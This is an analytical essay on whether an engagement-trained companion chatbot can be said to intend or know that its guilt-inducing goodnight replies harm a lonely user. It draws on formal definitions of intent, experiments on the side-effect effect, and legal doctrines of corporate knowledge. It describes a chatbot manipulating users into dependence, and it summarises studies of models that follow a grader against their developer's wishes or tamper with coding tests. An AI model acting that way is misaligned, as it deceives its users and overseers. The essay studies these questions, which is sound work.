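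Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, make this test exact. They describe an agent by the situations it considers possible, the probability it gives to each, and a utility function, which assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. EU(a), the expected utility of action a, is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. Let EU(a′ | X as under a) be the expected utility of another action a′ if the outcomes in the set X turned out as they would have after a. The agent intends to affect the outcomes O by doing a if some set O′ that contains O meets two conditions:

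EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′ | O′ as under a)

EU(a) > max EU(a′ | O* as under a), for every smaller set O* within O′

The maximum ranges over a reference set of alternative actions. The first condition is that some alternative is at least as good as a once the outcomes in O′ are certain. The second is that making only some of those outcomes certain would not be enough. The first identifies outcomes that account for the choice, and the second excludes any that play no part in it.

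An agent can intend to affect an outcome without intending the result it gets. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether he lives, but if the operation fails, she did not intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a condition for intending to bring about a particular result o. It must be possible after the action, and no other possible result may be better for the agent:

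P(O = o after a) > 0, and EU(O = o) ≥ EU(O = o*) for every other possible result o*

### The guilt reply under two rewards

Suppose that a system's utility is simply its reward, and that it can send only the guilt reply or the plain goodbye. In one version, the system earns 1 point if the user stays tonight. As with the two-choice program, the probability that she stays is 0.40 after the guilt reply and 0.10 after the plain goodbye. In the other version, the system earns 5 points for a month's visits, plus 10 if she becomes dependent. For simplicity, assume that in both versions the guilt reply always makes her dependent and the plain goodbye never does.

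| Reply | Value if only tonight's stay is rewarded | Value if a month's visits are rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt reply | 0.40 | 15 |
| Plain goodbye | 0.10 | 5 |
| Plain goodbye, if she becomes dependent anyway | 0.10 | 15 |
| Plain goodbye, if she is as likely to stay tonight as after the guilt reply | 0.40 | 5 |

If only tonight counts, the guilt reply is still better when the user's dependence is guaranteed (0.40 against 0.10), so dependence alone does not meet the first condition. Dependence and her staying tonight together meet it, but her staying also meets it on its own, so the larger set fails the second condition. The system therefore intends to affect whether she stays. Since staying is the better result for the system, it intends her to stay, and her dependence is a side effect.

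If the month counts, making dependence certain raises the value of the plain goodbye to 15, the same as the guilt reply, and a tie is enough to meet the first condition. The second condition also holds, because the plain goodbye is worth only 5 when nothing is made certain. Dependence is the only possible result of the guilt reply here, so the additional condition holds too. The system therefore intends the user to become dependent, as a means to more visits.

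The reply and its effects on the user are the same in both versions, and only the period over which the developer counts the reward differs. A developer might replace a reward for the next ten minutes with one for the next month, perhaps hoping to encourage lasting satisfaction. That change could turn dependence from a side effect into a means of earning the reward. The same problem arises with the recommenders that Carroll and colleagues studied.

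The system can do the calculation without having the information that dependence is bad for the user. It could intend her dependence while representing it only as a source of visits. So knowing that an outcome is harmful is neither necessary nor sufficient for intending it.

A system that counts only tonight's engagement can still intend a harm as a means. Suppose it predicts that the reply works by making the user feel guilty. If she were certain to feel just as guilty after a plain goodbye, she would stay with probability 0.40 after that too, and the system would lose nothing by sending the plain goodbye instead. It therefore intends her guilt. Guilt did not explain why people stayed in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, but intent depends on what the system predicts, even if that prediction is wrong.

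A real reward might count both tonight's stay and later visits. If staying tonight added one point to the month's total, the guilt reply would be worth 15.40 and the plain goodbye 5.10. Making dependence certain would raise the plain goodbye's value only to 15.10. Dependence and tonight's stay are both needed to produce a tie, so both count as intended. The definition lets O be part of a larger set to cover cases like this. People, too, often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone.

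But the definition doesn't measure how much each reason matters. If dependence added only 0.01 points to a reward for tonight's stay, the guilt reply would be worth 0.41 and the plain goodbye 0.10. Dependence would still count as intended, although the system would have sent the same reply without those 0.01 points. Reporting how much of the guilt reply's advantage comes from dependence would be more informative. That share is 3% here (0.01 of 0.31 points) and 97% in the previous case (10 of 10.3 points).

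### Users who would have stayed anyway

Some users would have stayed after a plain goodbye, and it seems wrong to say that the guilt reply intentionally kept them. Ward and colleagues revise the definition to deal with such cases. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing replies, and they use the word "setting" for each way that factors outside the system's control could turn out. A system with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes O in setting e if there is an alternative policy π̂ and a set of outcomes Y, containing O, such that:

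EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂ | Y as under π in the settings W)

Here W specifies the settings in which each outcome in Y is guaranteed, and the settings for O must include e. As before, the condition must fail for any smaller Y or W.

Suppose that, of 100 users, 10 stay whatever the chatbot replies, 30 stay only after the guilt reply, and 60 leave in any case. If only tonight counts, making those 30 stay after a plain goodbye raises that reply's value from 0.10 to 0.40, which ties it with the guilt reply. The smallest W for staying is therefore those 30 users, so the system intentionally keeps them but not the 10 who would have stayed anyway. The results for dependence don't change. If only tonight counts, adding dependence to Y makes no difference, so the smallest Y leaves it out. If the month counts, making dependence certain in every setting is enough by itself to produce the tie.

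This revision also corrects an odd result of the earlier definition. Ward and colleagues imagine a recommender that gains most when a user falls asleep with the app running, though it cannot cause the user to fall asleep. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender intends only this outcome, because it is the best possible one. On the revised definition, a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if, according to its own model of the world, it can influence that outcome.

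Neither definition covers oblique intent, so the deaths of the bomber's passengers are unintended under both, but that does not excuse them. Under the doctrine of double effect, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner summarise it, an action with a bad side effect is permissible only if the agent intends a good effect that outweighs it. The app's benefit from an extra hour of chatting would hardly outweigh a lonely user's lost sleep.

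### Choosing the outcomes and the alternatives

The results also depend on how we divide the world into outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop. If being hit and dying are separate outcomes, the person who diverts the trolley intends the man to be hit but not to die. If they are a single outcome, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the two as a single outcome if she cannot imagine hitting him without killing him.

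"Dependence" divides in the same way, into coming back every evening and being unable to bear an evening alone. If the system represents the visits as causing the loneliness, it intends the visits, and the loneliness is a side effect. If it represents the loneliness as causing the visits, making the user lonely is a means of bringing her back. An investigator would therefore need to know whether the system represents these outcomes separately, and which it represents as causing the other.

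The choice of alternatives also affects what counts as intended. Suppose the system is rewarded for the month, and its only alternative to the guilt reply is a teasing hint that is worth 14 and also makes the user dependent. Because the hint already creates dependence, making dependence certain doesn't improve it, so dependence no longer counts as intended. A company could get this result by giving its chatbot only replies that foster dependence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's remedy is to include in the reference set what society would regard as the moral choice. If the plain goodbye is included, dependence counts as intended again.

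### Whose goal is it?

We have so far treated the reward as the system's own utility. But the reward is the developer's measure, and a trained model may not represent it at all. The model might have learned a different goal that happened to earn the reward during training, or only a tendency to behave in certain ways.

Ward and colleagues offer a version of their test that doesn't require knowing the system's goal. If Γ(M) is the policy that a system adopts in an environment M, the system intends the outcomes Y if making them certain changes the policy:

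Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y as under the original policy)

Y must again be as small as possible. They apply this test to a program that other researchers had trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and kept heading for the end. Getting the coin was therefore not the program's goal, although it was the developers' goal. A program trained with coins in many different places did change its route when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

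Researchers could test a companion chatbot in the same way by having the user write "Goodnight! Actually, I'll stay another hour." If the chatbot still sent the guilt-inducing reply, the reply's purpose was probably not to keep the user there that night.

The two-choice program fails this test once its training is over. Its scores are fixed, so it sends the guilt reply just as often to a user who is certain to stay. But the training procedure passes. If users had stayed equally often after either reply, neither score would have moved, and the program would still send the guilt reply half the time instead of 90%. Evolution would also pass, because if wasps carried an orchid's pollen whatever it smelled like, a scent that used up any of the plant's resources would tend to disappear. But few people would conclude that evolution has intentions. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers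 a very broad range of systems, and they consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles an agent that maximises utility.

A model might also represent the reward and pursue it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) summarise their study of OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one example, a user asks a version of the model from late in training for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, which they define as representing the grader and acting on beliefs about what it rewards.

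In the experiment on broken promises, the invented documents described what OpenAI's leadership wanted and what the grader wanted, and the two always conflicted. The late version that usually broke its promise had therefore also learned that its developer wanted honesty, but it followed the grader anyway. Without this conflict, the result would be ambiguous, because a model that learns only what the grader rewards might infer that its developer wants the same thing and follow the grader to please the developer.

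Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency when no moral question was at stake. They gave copies of four successive versions of o3 documents with conflicting information about who preferred which coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little during training. So the model was not simply becoming more responsive to whatever it learned from the documents.

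Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to favour what the grader prefers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of two open models that passed coding tests by tampering with them. Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often each model used a coding style when the grader preferred it than when another party did. The average difference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the increase was smaller, from 2 points to 15.

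This is good evidence that training can teach a model to please its grader, but weak evidence about companion chatbots. The results for o3 come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, where what a grader checks is often obvious. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might reason about graders in such tasks but rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat. Their method also cannot show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

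Even a companion that did pursue its reward might not aim to make its user dependent. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward in the current episode, the stretch of activity that training scores together. If an episode is one evening's chat, the user's dependence next month doesn't increase that reward and is a side effect, but if an episode lasts a month, dependence could be a means to reward. *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motivations are at least about as plausible as this one, so an investigator could not assume that the system's own goal covers the same period as its reward.

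### Do the definitions assume what is in dispute?

Someone who doubts that language models have beliefs will object that these definitions assume them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the agent's probabilities and utilities, and Ward and colleagues start from the agent's own model of what causes what. The objection is right about the definitions, but the calculation for a month's visits still shows that dependence would be a means for a system that predicts dependence and values the visits. It can't show that any chatbot is such a system.

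The behavioural test seems to avoid this problem, since it only requires observing what the system does. Ward and colleagues prove that it gives the same answers as their belief-based definition if the system meets two conditions: it chooses the best policy however its environment changes, and it departs from the alternative only when it gains by doing so. If a system doesn't meet these conditions, a change in its behaviour may have nothing to do with intent. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, roughly meets them, but concede that it is unclear how far language models meet them.

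One of their own tests shows how this can happen. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. This suggests that it had intended him to get help. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, and refused to translate them when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applying the test naively would lead us to conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make the explosive. More likely, GPT-4 refused because the added sentence named the explosive, which either revealed what the instructions were for or made GPT-4 more cautious.

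A test for dependence could go wrong in the same way. Suppose researchers add a note that the user is already dependent on the companion, and the guilt replies stop. That could mean that dependence was the aim, or only that the word "dependent" made the companion more careful. The researchers could check by using a note that the user is dependent on a different chatbot. This note contains the same word but doesn't imply that the companion has already achieved its supposed aim. If the guilt replies stopped with this note too, the original result would not be evidence that the companion had aimed at dependence.

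They could also adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues, using invented documents to teach one copy of the companion that dependent users visit more often, and another copy that dependent users soon delete the app. If the companion makes users dependent as a means of getting more visits, the first copy should send more guilt replies than the second, especially to users who might become dependent as a result. An interpretationist could accept this as good evidence of intent. A representationalist would also want to find the prediction about dependence in the model's internal activity and show that altering it changes the reply.

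## Why do people say that an AI knew, and how far can the judgement be trusted?

Someone who reads a transcript of the goodnight exchange may feel certain that the chatbot knew it was hurting the user, even though they can't see the model's activations and have run no tests on it. People make such judgements about one another all the time, mostly without trouble. How far this one can be trusted depends on what people use the word "knew" for and what makes them more likely to use it.

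### What the word is for

Saying that someone knows something helps us predict what they will do. If Maria knows the bridge is closed, we expect her to take another road, warn a friend who is driving that way, and tell us if we ask.

People also use the word to point out whom to ask. The philosopher Edward Craig argued in 1990 that people have a concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good informants. If a traveller wants to cross a frozen river and needs to find out whether the ice will hold, someone can direct her to a good informant by saying "ask Tom, he knows".

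Saying that an AI knew also supports blame, because it rules out ignorance as an excuse. For example, a host who serves peanuts to an allergic guest has an excuse only if he didn't know about the allergy.

Saying that an AI knows something helps us predict some of its behaviour. A user who assumes that her AI companion knows she is lonely may correctly expect it to mention her loneliness again. But we would also expect someone who knows that a drug is dangerous to act accordingly from one conversation to the next, and the therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained did not. Craig's use of "knows", to identify good informants, works better for machines because it requires only reliable answers. Even so, a chatbot that reliably answers whether guilt trips hurt lonely people can be unreliable about whether it uses guilt trips itself.

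In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) describe philosophical accounts on which blame expresses resentment or aims to make the wrongdoer feel sorry. They note that a robot seems the wrong kind of target for either. Yet people do blame machines, and wanting to blame someone may affect whether they say that person knew.

### The chairman who didn't care

In a story that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment as predicted. In a second version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

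Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park whether the chairman had affected the environment intentionally. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs classic experiments for AI models to take part in, 82% said yes when the programme harmed the environment and 23% said yes when it helped. Philosophers call this difference the side-effect effect.

James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter reported in 2010 that the effect extends to knowledge. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the chairman knew what the programme would do to the environment, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.25 when the programme would harm the environment and 0.91 when it would help. When Beebe and Jensen later made people choose between yes and no, 68% said that he knew about the harm and only 16% that he knew about the help. The chairman has the same evidence in both versions, his vice-president's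 word, so most theories of knowledge imply that he knows in both or in neither.

### Why bad outcomes attract the word

One explanation is that people are biased: they want to hold the chairman responsible, and agreeing that he "knew" is a way to do so. In *The problem of ESEE knowledge*, Turri tested how far people will go in attributing knowledge, using stories about a chief executive who hears that a new programme will harm, or improve, the local water. In some versions the prediction comes true. In others it is wrong, or the water changes only because of something unrelated that he doesn't know about. One group rated their agreement that he "knows" from 1 to 5, and another chose between "really knows" and "only thinks he knows".

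| What happens to the water | Agreement, harm | Agreement, help | "Really knows", harm | "Really knows", help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It changes as predicted | 4.79 | 3.77 | 84% | 50% |
| It does not change | 4.76 | 3.00 | 33% | 11% |
| It changes by coincidence | 4.24 | 3.74 | 15% | 14% |

People agreed just as strongly that the executive knew about the harm when no harm occurred, although nobody can know something false. Average agreement was still 3.6 in a version where he rejected the warning and so didn't believe it. People were neutral on average about whether he knew in the most extreme version, where the vice-president mentioned a "very, very small chance" of harm, the executive denied even that, and the water was fine. Turri suspects that many were really agreeing with something like "The CEO is a world-class jerk".

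But blame can't explain the whole effect. Turri reports that Buckwalter found the same effect when he asked whether a third party who couldn't be held responsible knew. The forced choice also made people far more discriminating, but they were still more willing to say "really knows" about a harm that occurred than about a benefit that occurred. Turri takes this smaller effect as a sign that people may be using the word competently. On this view, the moral importance of an outcome helps determine whether someone counts as knowing about it.

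Mark Alfano, Beebe and Brian Robinson also think that people's judgements are reasonable, but they give a different explanation. A warning that your plan will break a norm gives you cause to think about it, so you are likely to form a belief about the harm. A remark that your plan will incidentally do some good is easier to ignore. Observers therefore have better grounds to attribute a belief, and hence knowledge, in the harm version. The norm need not be a moral one, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a similar proposal by Uttich and Lombrozo that people respond to broken norms of any kind.

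This explanation has trouble with unlikely harms. Beebe and Jensen found that people tended to agree that the chairman knew the programme would harm the environment even when the vice-president had mentioned only a slight chance of harm. Thinking hard about a slight chance should not convince anyone that the harm will happen.

Katarzyna Paprzycka's omissions account handles such cases better. She argues that people see the chairman as failing in his duty not to do harm. For that failure to be intentional, he needs to know only that harm is possible. "He knew the environment would be harmed" is then shorthand for "he knew that his plan might harm the environment", which can be true even if the chance is small. There is no such duty when the outcome is good, so people hear "he knew the environment would be helped" as a prediction and judge it more strictly.

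She tested this with a case in which Brown puts one bullet into a six-chambered gun, spins the chamber, fires at Smith and kills him. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated "Brown knew that Smith would be killed" 0.4 on average. When Brown fired at a target in the same way, the average rating for "Brown knew that the bull's eye would be hit" was −1.1. In a second study, participants also chose a reason for their answer. Those who said that Brown knew mostly chose his awareness that Smith might die, and those who said that he didn't mostly chose the one-in-six odds.

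These explanations differ on whether people are making a mistake, but each gives a reason not to infer much about a chatbot's internal state from the feeling that it knew. If bias is responsible, the feeling partly reflects a wish to blame. If someone counts as knowing partly because the outcome was bad, "it knew" could be true partly because of what happened to the user, which is not a fact about the model's processing. The inference that Alfano and colleagues describe is sound for people, who tend to notice warnings of harm, but training for engagement does not necessarily give a chatbot that tendency.

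On Paprzycka's account, "it knew" may be true but mean less than it seems to. The chatbot would need to know about the harm in general and recognise its reply as the kind that can cause it, but it would not need to predict that this user will lie awake tonight. People who say "it knew" could make the claim clearer by specifying whether the chatbot knew that the reply *would* hurt her or that it *might*.

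### Has the effect been explained away?

In 2021 Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported that they had made the original side-effect effect disappear. They suspected that people call the chairman's harm intentional only because they have no other way to condemn him. So they gave people the statement that he did not harm the environment intentionally, but harmed it knowingly and deserved blame. People tended to agree with it.

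Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler reply in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* that participants may have agreed because of the second half of the sentence. They asked 67 people to rank four combinations of the two halves. More than half put "intentionally, and to blame" first, and only 21% chose "not intentionally, but to blame". In another study, 54 people first rated whether the chairman knowingly did harm and deserved blame, which gave them a chance to condemn him. They then rated whether he did it intentionally. None of them agreed with the first statement but disagreed with the second.

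Sytsma and colleagues asked people to rate four statements about the chairman, each saying that he harmed the environment either intentionally or unintentionally, and that he either was or wasn't to blame. Exactly half agreed with both the statement that he did it intentionally and was to blame and the statement that he did it unintentionally but was to blame. One possible reason is that "intentionally" has a narrow sense that requires wanting the outcome and a wide sense that requires only knowing about it. These senses resemble the legal concepts of direct intent and a loose form of oblique intent, so people who argue about whether a chatbot hurt someone intentionally may be using different senses of the word.

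The dispute does little to undermine the effect on knowledge. Lindauer and Southwood's sentence described the chairman as acting knowingly, so people could not use it to condemn him while denying that he knew.

### From chairmen to robots

Stuart and Kneer tested whether people attribute knowledge to machines as they do to humans. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Either heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill, or a dry season left many people with serious health problems.

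Participants generally attributed similar levels of knowledge, and of desire to pollute, to Jarvis whether he was a human, a company or a robot, and they judged the action about equally wrong. They also rated four statements side by side: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information that he would, and that he was aware that he would. People did not favour the cautious or metaphorical wording more for the robot than for the human or the company, although Stuart and Kneer had predicted in an earlier draft that people would be more likely to say that the robot didn't "really" know.

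They conclude that people mean it when they say that a robot knows, but the experiment is weaker evidence than that suggests. The story stated "Jarvis knows this", so participants who agreed were partly repeating what they had read. Participants also didn't have to choose between the four statements, and someone who thinks that a robot merely has information can agree with all of them. A forced choice greatly changed the answers about Turri's executive and might do the same for the robot.

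When people fell ill, however, participants attributed less knowledge to a robot that knew about the pollution than to a human who did, and they blamed the robot less than when nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once harm has occurred, people look for a human who can answer for it. The chairman's case seems to show the opposite, since a bad side effect made people more willing to say that he knew. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but in both, people's judgements about knowledge may depend partly on whom they want to hold responsible.

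Some recent work looks at chatbots more directly, but it measures judgments close to "it knew", not that judgment itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a survey by Colombatto and Fleming in which most of a representative US sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users did so more. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that describing a model as a companion changes which mental capacities people think it has. A companion app's marketing may therefore encourage people to say "it knew", whatever the model does. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, adds that the same words about a chatbot's consciousness can express pretence, ordinary belief or delusion. Someone who says "it knew" could presumably be expressing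 any of the three.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people to rate how far an AI system could foresee a harm, which is the nearest measure to knowledge of harm. In their stories, the system hacks bank accounts to make money for a user. People rated its foresight at 69 out of 100 when the user had only asked for money and the system chose to hack, but at 52 when the user had told it to hack. Yet the second system had at least as much information about what it was doing, because the user had given it explicit instructions. People seem to have inferred foresight from the system's freedom to choose. They may do the same with a companion chatbot that writes replies that make users feel guilty without being told to. However, the difference disappeared in a later version of the stories that included the developer.

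### Who is blamed when the machine "knew"?

If people blame an AI because it seems to know about a harm, they might blame the company behind it less. Joo (2024) examined this in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, using three studies based on real incidents, such as an algorithm that put hospital administrators ahead of front-line doctors for vaccines. In the first study, 180 people divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

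In the second study, Joo varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants read that the AI was named Tay and was a tall 30-year-old who likes hiking and has a dog. They rated the AI's fault at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 2.4 among those who read about a nameless program. But here participants rated each party on its own scale, and those who read about Tay did not fault the company less. They rated its fault at 6.0, compared with 5.6 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

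The third study again asked people to divide 100% of the blame, so any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. Giving the AI a name and a personality raised its share from 6% to 10%, and the company's fell from 29% to 23%. The evidence that companies escape blame therefore depends on how Joo asked the question, and the company received more blame than the AI throughout. People can evidently blame an AI and its maker at once. Carro and Lagnado likewise found that adding a negligent developer to the story lowered ratings of the user but hardly changed ratings of the AI.

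Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied how people reassign an AI's share of fault when they can't leave it with the AI. Acting as jurors, 199 Americans divided fault in cases such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice or an AI system that deleted a business's data. Of those who passed the checks, 36% gave the AI some fault. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

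Three participants first divided the fault in a case about a leaked manuscript in the same way: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the person who used it and 15% to the AI. One later moved the AI's whole 15% to the company. Another ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, so the company's share fell. In 73% of the cases where the AI had received some fault, the victim, the user or both ended up with part of its share. Some of that is arithmetic, since the remaining shares have to grow to reach 100%. But in 27% of cases, the victim or the user took on more than a proportional increase would explain.

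In the goodnight example, the user is also the victim. If people go from saying that the chatbot knew to saying that a chatbot can't be at fault, some may conclude that she should have logged off.

Nguyen and colleagues, unlike Joo, found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing a mind in it, with correlations of about 0.1. They asked about the AI systems that participants use every day, not the one in the story, and this may have hidden a stronger link. But some participants blamed the AI for reasons that don't require a mind, such as that it had deleted the files. Blaming a chatbot may be less closely tied to thinking that it knew than Stuart and Kneer's account suggests.

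### The chairman and the chatbot

The chairman resembles a system trained for engagement. He cares about profit and not about the environment. The system is rewarded when the user sends another message, and her lost sleep doesn't affect the reward. A reader who keeps this in mind will find in the guilt reply almost exactly the kind of story that leads people to say "he knew".

In Knobe's story, the vice-president tells the chairman about the harm and he answers, so he has the information and disregards it. Nobody warns the companion chatbot before it replies, and any general knowledge it has of the harm may play no part in the reply. The story makes it easy to assume that the chatbot also had the information and disregarded it.

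Turri's figures show roughly how little the intuition proves. Suppose we have to guess from a participant's answer whether they read the story in which the harm happened or the one in which it didn't, and both are equally likely. A high agreement rating would hardly help, because the average ratings for the two stories were 4.79 and 4.76. The answer "really knows" would raise the chance that it was the first story from 50% to 72% (0.84 / (0.84 + 0.33)). Turri's participants had also read exactly what the executive heard, believed and did, whereas a reader of the goodnight transcript has no such account of the chatbot.

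Asking another language model to judge may not remove this bias. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that fine-tuning strengthened the side-effect effect in every model tested, so a chatbot may also be more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is bad.

A reader can partly correct for the effect by imagining the same behaviour with a good outcome. Suppose a man who has been drinking says goodnight to his companion chatbot before driving home. The chatbot sends the same guilt-inducing reply, for the same reward, and he stays to console it until he is sober. Few people would say that the chatbot knew it was keeping him safe. If the lonely user's transcript contains no more evidence of foresight than his, any extra confidence that the chatbot knew it was hurting her comes from the harm itself.

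## Whose knowledge does the law ask about?

If the user in the goodnight example sued over her lost sleep, the court would ask what the people and companies behind the chatbot knew or should have known. For some claims, it would ask only whether the product was defective. It would not need to decide whether the chatbot knew that it was hurting her, because a chatbot is not a legal person and nobody can sue or prosecute it.

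### The grades of fault

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the mental state that an offence requires. Many US states take their definitions of these mental states at least partly from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed in 1962. The Code has four grades of fault, which the table applies to a manager at a companion app who approves guilt-inducing replies to users who say goodbye.

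| Grade | What it requires | The manager |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious aim is to bring about the result | He wants users to lose sleep |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | He wants more messages, and is practically certain that users will lose sleep |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | He has read that users may lose sleep, and approves the replies anyway |
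| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | The risk never occurs to him, though a reasonable manager would have thought of it |

Anyone who meets one grade also meets the grades below it. Knowledge in this sense is close to oblique intent.

"Practically certain" is a demanding test. If the guilt reply keeps a user in the chat only 40% of the time, the manager can't be practically certain that it will make any particular user lose sleep, so he is at most reckless with respect to her.

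Most lawsuits against chatbot companies are civil cases, in which an injured person, or a state acting for the public, seeks money or a court order. Negligence is often enough in these cases. Civil negligence requires only a failure to take reasonable care, whereas criminal negligence under the Model Penal Code requires a gross departure from it. Proving a higher grade of fault may also allow a jury to award punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim.

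### Choosing not to find out

Courts apply the doctrine of wilful blindness to defendants who deliberately avoid learning the facts, as a company might by never studying what its AI system's replies do to people. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove across the Mexican border with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment of his car. He said he hadn't known it was there, but there was evidence that he had avoided looking so that he could say this. The appeals court upheld his conviction, reasoning that a person can act "knowingly" if he is aware of a high probability that something is true and deliberately avoids confirming it.

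Failing to ask questions is not enough, however. In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), which concerned a landlord who had rented a house to gamblers, Judge Richard Posner wrote that a legal "ostrich" acts to avoid learning the truth, rather than just neglecting to follow up a suspicion. The court overturned the landlord's conviction because there was no evidence that he had done this. In 2011 the Supreme Court set out a similar test, under which the defendant must both believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

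A companion company that had never measured its users' sleep would probably not meet this test, though it might be negligent. It would look much more like wilful blindness if a pilot study suggested that guilt-inducing replies were keeping lonely users awake, and the managers cancelled the full study so that nobody could prove it. In court filings that became public in November 2025, US school districts alleged that Meta had stopped a study after early results suggested that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because its method was flawed. If that is true, Meta did not stop the study to avoid learning the truth.

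### When nobody in the company knows everything

Courts can treat a company as knowing something in two other ways. Constructive knowledge is what the company should have known, whether or not anyone there did. Imputed knowledge is what an employee actually knows and the law treats the employer as knowing too, generally because it matters to the employee's duties. If a support worker reads an email from a user who can't sleep because her AI companion begs her to stay, the company generally counts as knowing about that complaint, even if the worker tells nobody.

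If the user complains only to the chatbot, her complaint doesn't become the company's knowledge in the way it would if she had told an employee. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which summarises the rules for people who act on behalf of others, treats a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it, not as an agent whose knowledge counts as theirs. Her lawyer could still argue that the company had constructive knowledge, because it stored her messages and could have searched them.

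The problem is harder when the relevant facts are spread across several employees. Suppose an engineer knows that the chatbot earns a reward when users write again after saying goodnight. A tester knows that the chatbot often makes users feel guilty, and a support worker knows that some users are losing sleep, but none of the three knows all of this.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed the jury to add such pieces together. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports the law required. The court held that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. Otherwise a company could avoid knowledge by dividing up the work. Other courts have resisted this approach. In 2010 another appeals court refused to let the government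 combine innocent employees' knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. English criminal law traditionally looked for a "directing mind", someone senior enough that their state of mind counted as the company's.

The objection to adding up different people's knowledge is that the total may not guide anyone's conduct. The same gap can arise inside a language model when it has general information about guilt and information about a particular user but doesn't use them together in its reply. Adding up also works better for facts than for aims. Facts known separately by three employees can together amount to a warning that the company should have pieced together, but if none of the three had the purpose of hurting users, adding up their aims doesn't produce one.

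When software acts unsupervised, a court may ask what its programmer knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange had led automated programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. The exchange argued that the trades were void because the seller knew the buyers were making a mistake. Because the seller had acted only through its program, Singapore's highest court asked what the programmer had known, and found that he did not have the required knowledge.

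The judges relied on the program being deterministic, so that it did exactly what the programmer had specified. That reasoning is hard to apply to a companion chatbot whose guilt-inducing reply results from training, since no programmer had that reply in mind. The nearest equivalent would be to ask what the developers knew about the reward they chose and the replies they saw in testing.

### One user in ten thousand

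A company can be unable to predict harm to any particular user and still be nearly certain that it will harm someone. Let p be the risk to each user and n the number of users. If the risks are independent:

expected number of users harmed = n × p

P(at least one user is harmed) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of a million users has a one in 10,000 risk of being harmed, the expected number harmed is 100. The actual number would usually be between about 80 and 120, and the probability that nobody is harmed is roughly 4 in 10^44. Even with about 46,000 users, the company could be 99% sure that it would harm at least one.

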